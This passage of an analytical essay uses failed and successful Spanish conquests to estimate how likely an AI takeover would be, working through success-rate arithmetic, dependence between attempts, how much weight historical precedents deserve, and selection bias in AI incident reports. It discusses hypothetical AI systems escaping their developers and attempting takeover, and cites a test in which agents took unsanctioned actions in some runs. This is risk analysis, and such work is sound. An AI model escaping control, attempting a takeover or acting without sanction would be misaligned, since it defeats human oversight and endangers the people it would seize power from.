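Kokotajlo argues that better equipment can't explain the conquest, partly by using a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them to expert level, and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He may be right, but nobody can run that experiment. The Spanish expeditions that failed are a more useful test, because they had both the same weapons and Spanish commanders.

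Whatever the size of the Spaniards' advantage, it was enough in only about three attempts out of ten. This counts against the strong form of the claim, which is that a modest advantage is usually enough. Small European forces also achieved less against the large inland states of Asia, where their advantage was smaller. That suggests the size of the advantage mattered a great deal, which the three famous victories alone could not have shown.

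The victories Kokotajlo cites don't support the claim that takeover is likely, because he could have found them whether the success rate was low or high. Only a count that includes failed attempts could support it.

### From failures to a rate

If there are *k* failures for every success, the success rate is 1/(1 + *k*). Kokotajlo's guess of one or two failures per success, which the Spanish expeditions roughly support, implies a rate between a third and a half. Ten failures per success would imply about 9 percent.

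For people who might be conquered, however, the important question is whether any attempt ever succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five attempts at 9 percent each, that is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 percent.

| Failures per success | Success rate | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
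|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 33% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

If there were ten failures per success instead of two, the success rate would be almost three quarters lower, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would only fall from near certainty to 85 percent. This supports Kokotajlo's remark that his argument would hold unless his guess was wrong by orders of magnitude. At a hundred failures per success, twenty attempts would probably all fail, and it would take about seventy to make at least one success more likely than not.

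We can't estimate the number of AI takeover attempts from sixteenth-century history, because it depends on how many AI systems would try. If only one ever tried, the chance of a takeover would equal the success rate for a single attempt.

### When one attempt affects the next

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, but attackers can learn from earlier attempts and so can defenders.

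Kokotajlo wrote in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the forum thread where he published his forecasts about Prescott, that Pizarro probably couldn't have taken Peru without knowing the stories of earlier Spanish conquests. Attackers can learn from failures too. Suppose the first of five attempts has a 9 percent chance of success, and what attackers learn from each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 3 percentage points. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 56 percent, compared with 38 percent if every attempt had a 9 percent chance.

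Kokotajlo also imagined the Aztecs spending the twenty years before the invasion as invisible observers in Spain and Hispaniola. With that warning, he thought, they would probably have crushed Cortés and many much larger invasions after him. In his view, a Spanish conquest, if it happened at all, would then have taken hundreds of years, like the British conquest of India.

His reading of Prescott suggested that the Aztecs knew nothing of fighting at night, did not appreciate the power of cannons and boats until they had faced them, and did not realise how much danger cavalry posed to their commanders. They learned these things fairly quickly, but only by losing battles. If defenders learned enough from each failed attempt to halve the next attacker's chances, and the first attempt had a 9 percent chance of success, five attempts would have only a 16 percent chance of producing at least one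 success. Further attempts could never raise the total above about 17 percent.

Later Spanish attempts on a territory succeeded less often than first attempts, but this does not by itself show that warnings worked. In the table of 23 attempts, 6 of the 14 first attempts were strict successes (43 percent), compared with 1 of the 9 later attempts (11 percent). By the generous definition the gap is smaller, at 7 of 14 and 3 of 9. A territory that fell to the first expedition did not face a second, so all the later attempts, five of them in or near Florida, were on places that had already defeated an expedition. Later attempts would therefore have done worse on average even if the defenders had learned nothing.

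Attempts can also succeed or fail together without anyone learning anything. Suppose nobody knows whether modern states are easy or hard targets for an AI system, but there is a 9 percent chance that they are so easy that every attempt would succeed. Otherwise, every attempt would fail. Each attempt then has a 9 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds is also 9 percent. Attempts by copies of the same AI system could come closer to this case, since copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

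Even if historians established that the success rate was exactly 9 percent, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed could be well above or below 38 percent. To narrow that estimate, they would need to record what each side knew about earlier attempts.

### How much of the rate applies to AI

A modest success rate would not reassure Kokotajlo. He wrote in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that if AI could do to humans what Cortés and Pizarro did to the peoples of Mexico and Peru, we would have good reason to be very worried. If only one expedition in eleven succeeded, expeditions would be a bad investment for their backers, but the people they landed among would still face a one-in-eleven risk of losing their country. That risk is high enough to justify precautions, since most homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely.

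Even a measured success rate for human conquests would be evidence about AI takeover only to the extent that the two are alike, and they differ in ways that could make an AI takeover easier or harder.

Kokotajlo thinks Cortés and Pizarro's claim to represent a powerful king may have been crucial in getting rulers to receive them with respect. An AI system that had escaped from its developers would have no such standing, though one deployed by a government might. The defenders would also be better equipped than the Aztecs were, because Kokotajlo imagines a world full of less capable AI systems, most of them under human control. He thinks one system might still take over with only a small lead over the others, but a sceptic can reply that small leads achieved much less in Asia than in Mexico.

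Other differences favour the AI system. Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI to be good at learning about an unfamiliar world. He also expects AI systems to work together well even while competing fiercely, whereas the Spaniards lost men and time to quarrels among themselves.

Nobody knows how large these effects are, or whether together they would raise or lower the rate. One crude way to allow for this is to give the historical rate only part of the weight in an estimate. Suppose a reader gives it a weight of 20 percent, and would otherwise put a small AI system's chance of success at 1 percent. A historical rate of 30 percent then leads to an estimate of 6.8 percent, and a historical rate of 9 percent leads to 2.6 percent. A reader who thinks AI systems have less in common with conquistadors might give history a weight of only 5 percent. The two estimates are then 2.5 and 1.4 percent, so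 an accurate historical rate matters less.

The weight a writer gives a precedent should not depend on which side it helps. One critic of arguments for AI risk complains that their supporters dismiss inconvenient history by saying that AI is different. For example, rulers have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, which might suggest that people could control AI systems too. The usual reply is that those populations had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. The critic objects that anyone can dismiss any base rate by imagining a future system extreme enough to make the comparison fail.

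The reply may still be correct. Another participant in that discussion argued that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI could take power from people. Reasoning about how such a system would work may be the best way to answer the second question. But a writer who takes this position can't count Cortés as strong evidence, because Cortés also had human goals and limited power. If AI is too different for the reassuring precedents to apply, the writer needs a separate argument that the frightening ones do.

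### Technologies that turned out to be safe

People who think the danger is exaggerated also choose their precedents by outcome. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI would save the world, and wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. He cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new inventions. *We're not all going to die*, a guest essay in Daily Maverick that praises Andreessen's, calls the site's warnings about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel "amusing in hindsight".

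Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, cited the same website later that month in a public debate on AI risk. He recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had feared the printing press, and that people had once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

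One critic accused both men of survivorship bias, a form of selection on the outcome in which people study only the cases that survived some test. A warning about a technology looks foolish only if the technology turned out to be safe. People who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody cites airships as an example of needless fear. The physiologist Yandell Henderson was also right when he warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, so his warning would be out of place in a collection meant to amuse.

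The charge is only partly fair. In the same essay, Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did enormous good. A commenter in the forum discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* did not remember LeCun basing his case on past false alarms, and thought he might have mentioned them only to set the mood. The commenter attributed that argument more to LeCun's debating partner, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

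Selection bias doesn't undermine one version of Andreessen's claim. If people panic about every important technology, whether or not it is dangerous, then a panic about AI is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Someone who ignores the panic still needs to know how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous, and a list of foolish warnings doesn't show that.

A fair test would start with warnings chosen without regard to what happened next, such as every warning about a new technology in one newspaper over ten years. It would also include harmful technologies that nobody warned about in time. For example, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators from about 1930, but scientists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

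Classifying outcomes would be as hard here as it is for conquests. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so a researcher who counts deaths could classify the warnings about cars as correct. Many people would still say the critics were wrong, and a researcher could call the warnings false alarms on the basis of whether people would give up their cars.

We could learn little about the worst outcomes even from a complete list of precedents, because nobody would be left to compile one if a technology had destroyed civilisation. The absence of past disasters on that scale is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

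### Incidents and runs

Direct observation of AI systems avoids the question of whether they resemble conquistadors or trains, but selection can still bias the observations. Journalists report on an AI agent that breaks the rules and ignore the many agents that do what people asked. Readers of a headline such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* learn that something happened but not how often. Incidents may also go unreported because nobody noticed them or because a company kept them to itself.

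An evaluation that reports every run shows how many times a failure occurred and how many times one could have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test (about 8 percent). The institute cautioned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

Such a rate measures how often agents misbehave in a particular test, not how often they could take over a country. It can also be subject to selection bias if institutes and companies publish only their most alarming or most reassuring results. But researchers can decide in advance what counts as misbehaviour, commit to publishing the result whatever it is, and run the same test on the next model, whereas historians can't rerun Cortés's conquest of Mexico to measure how often he would win.
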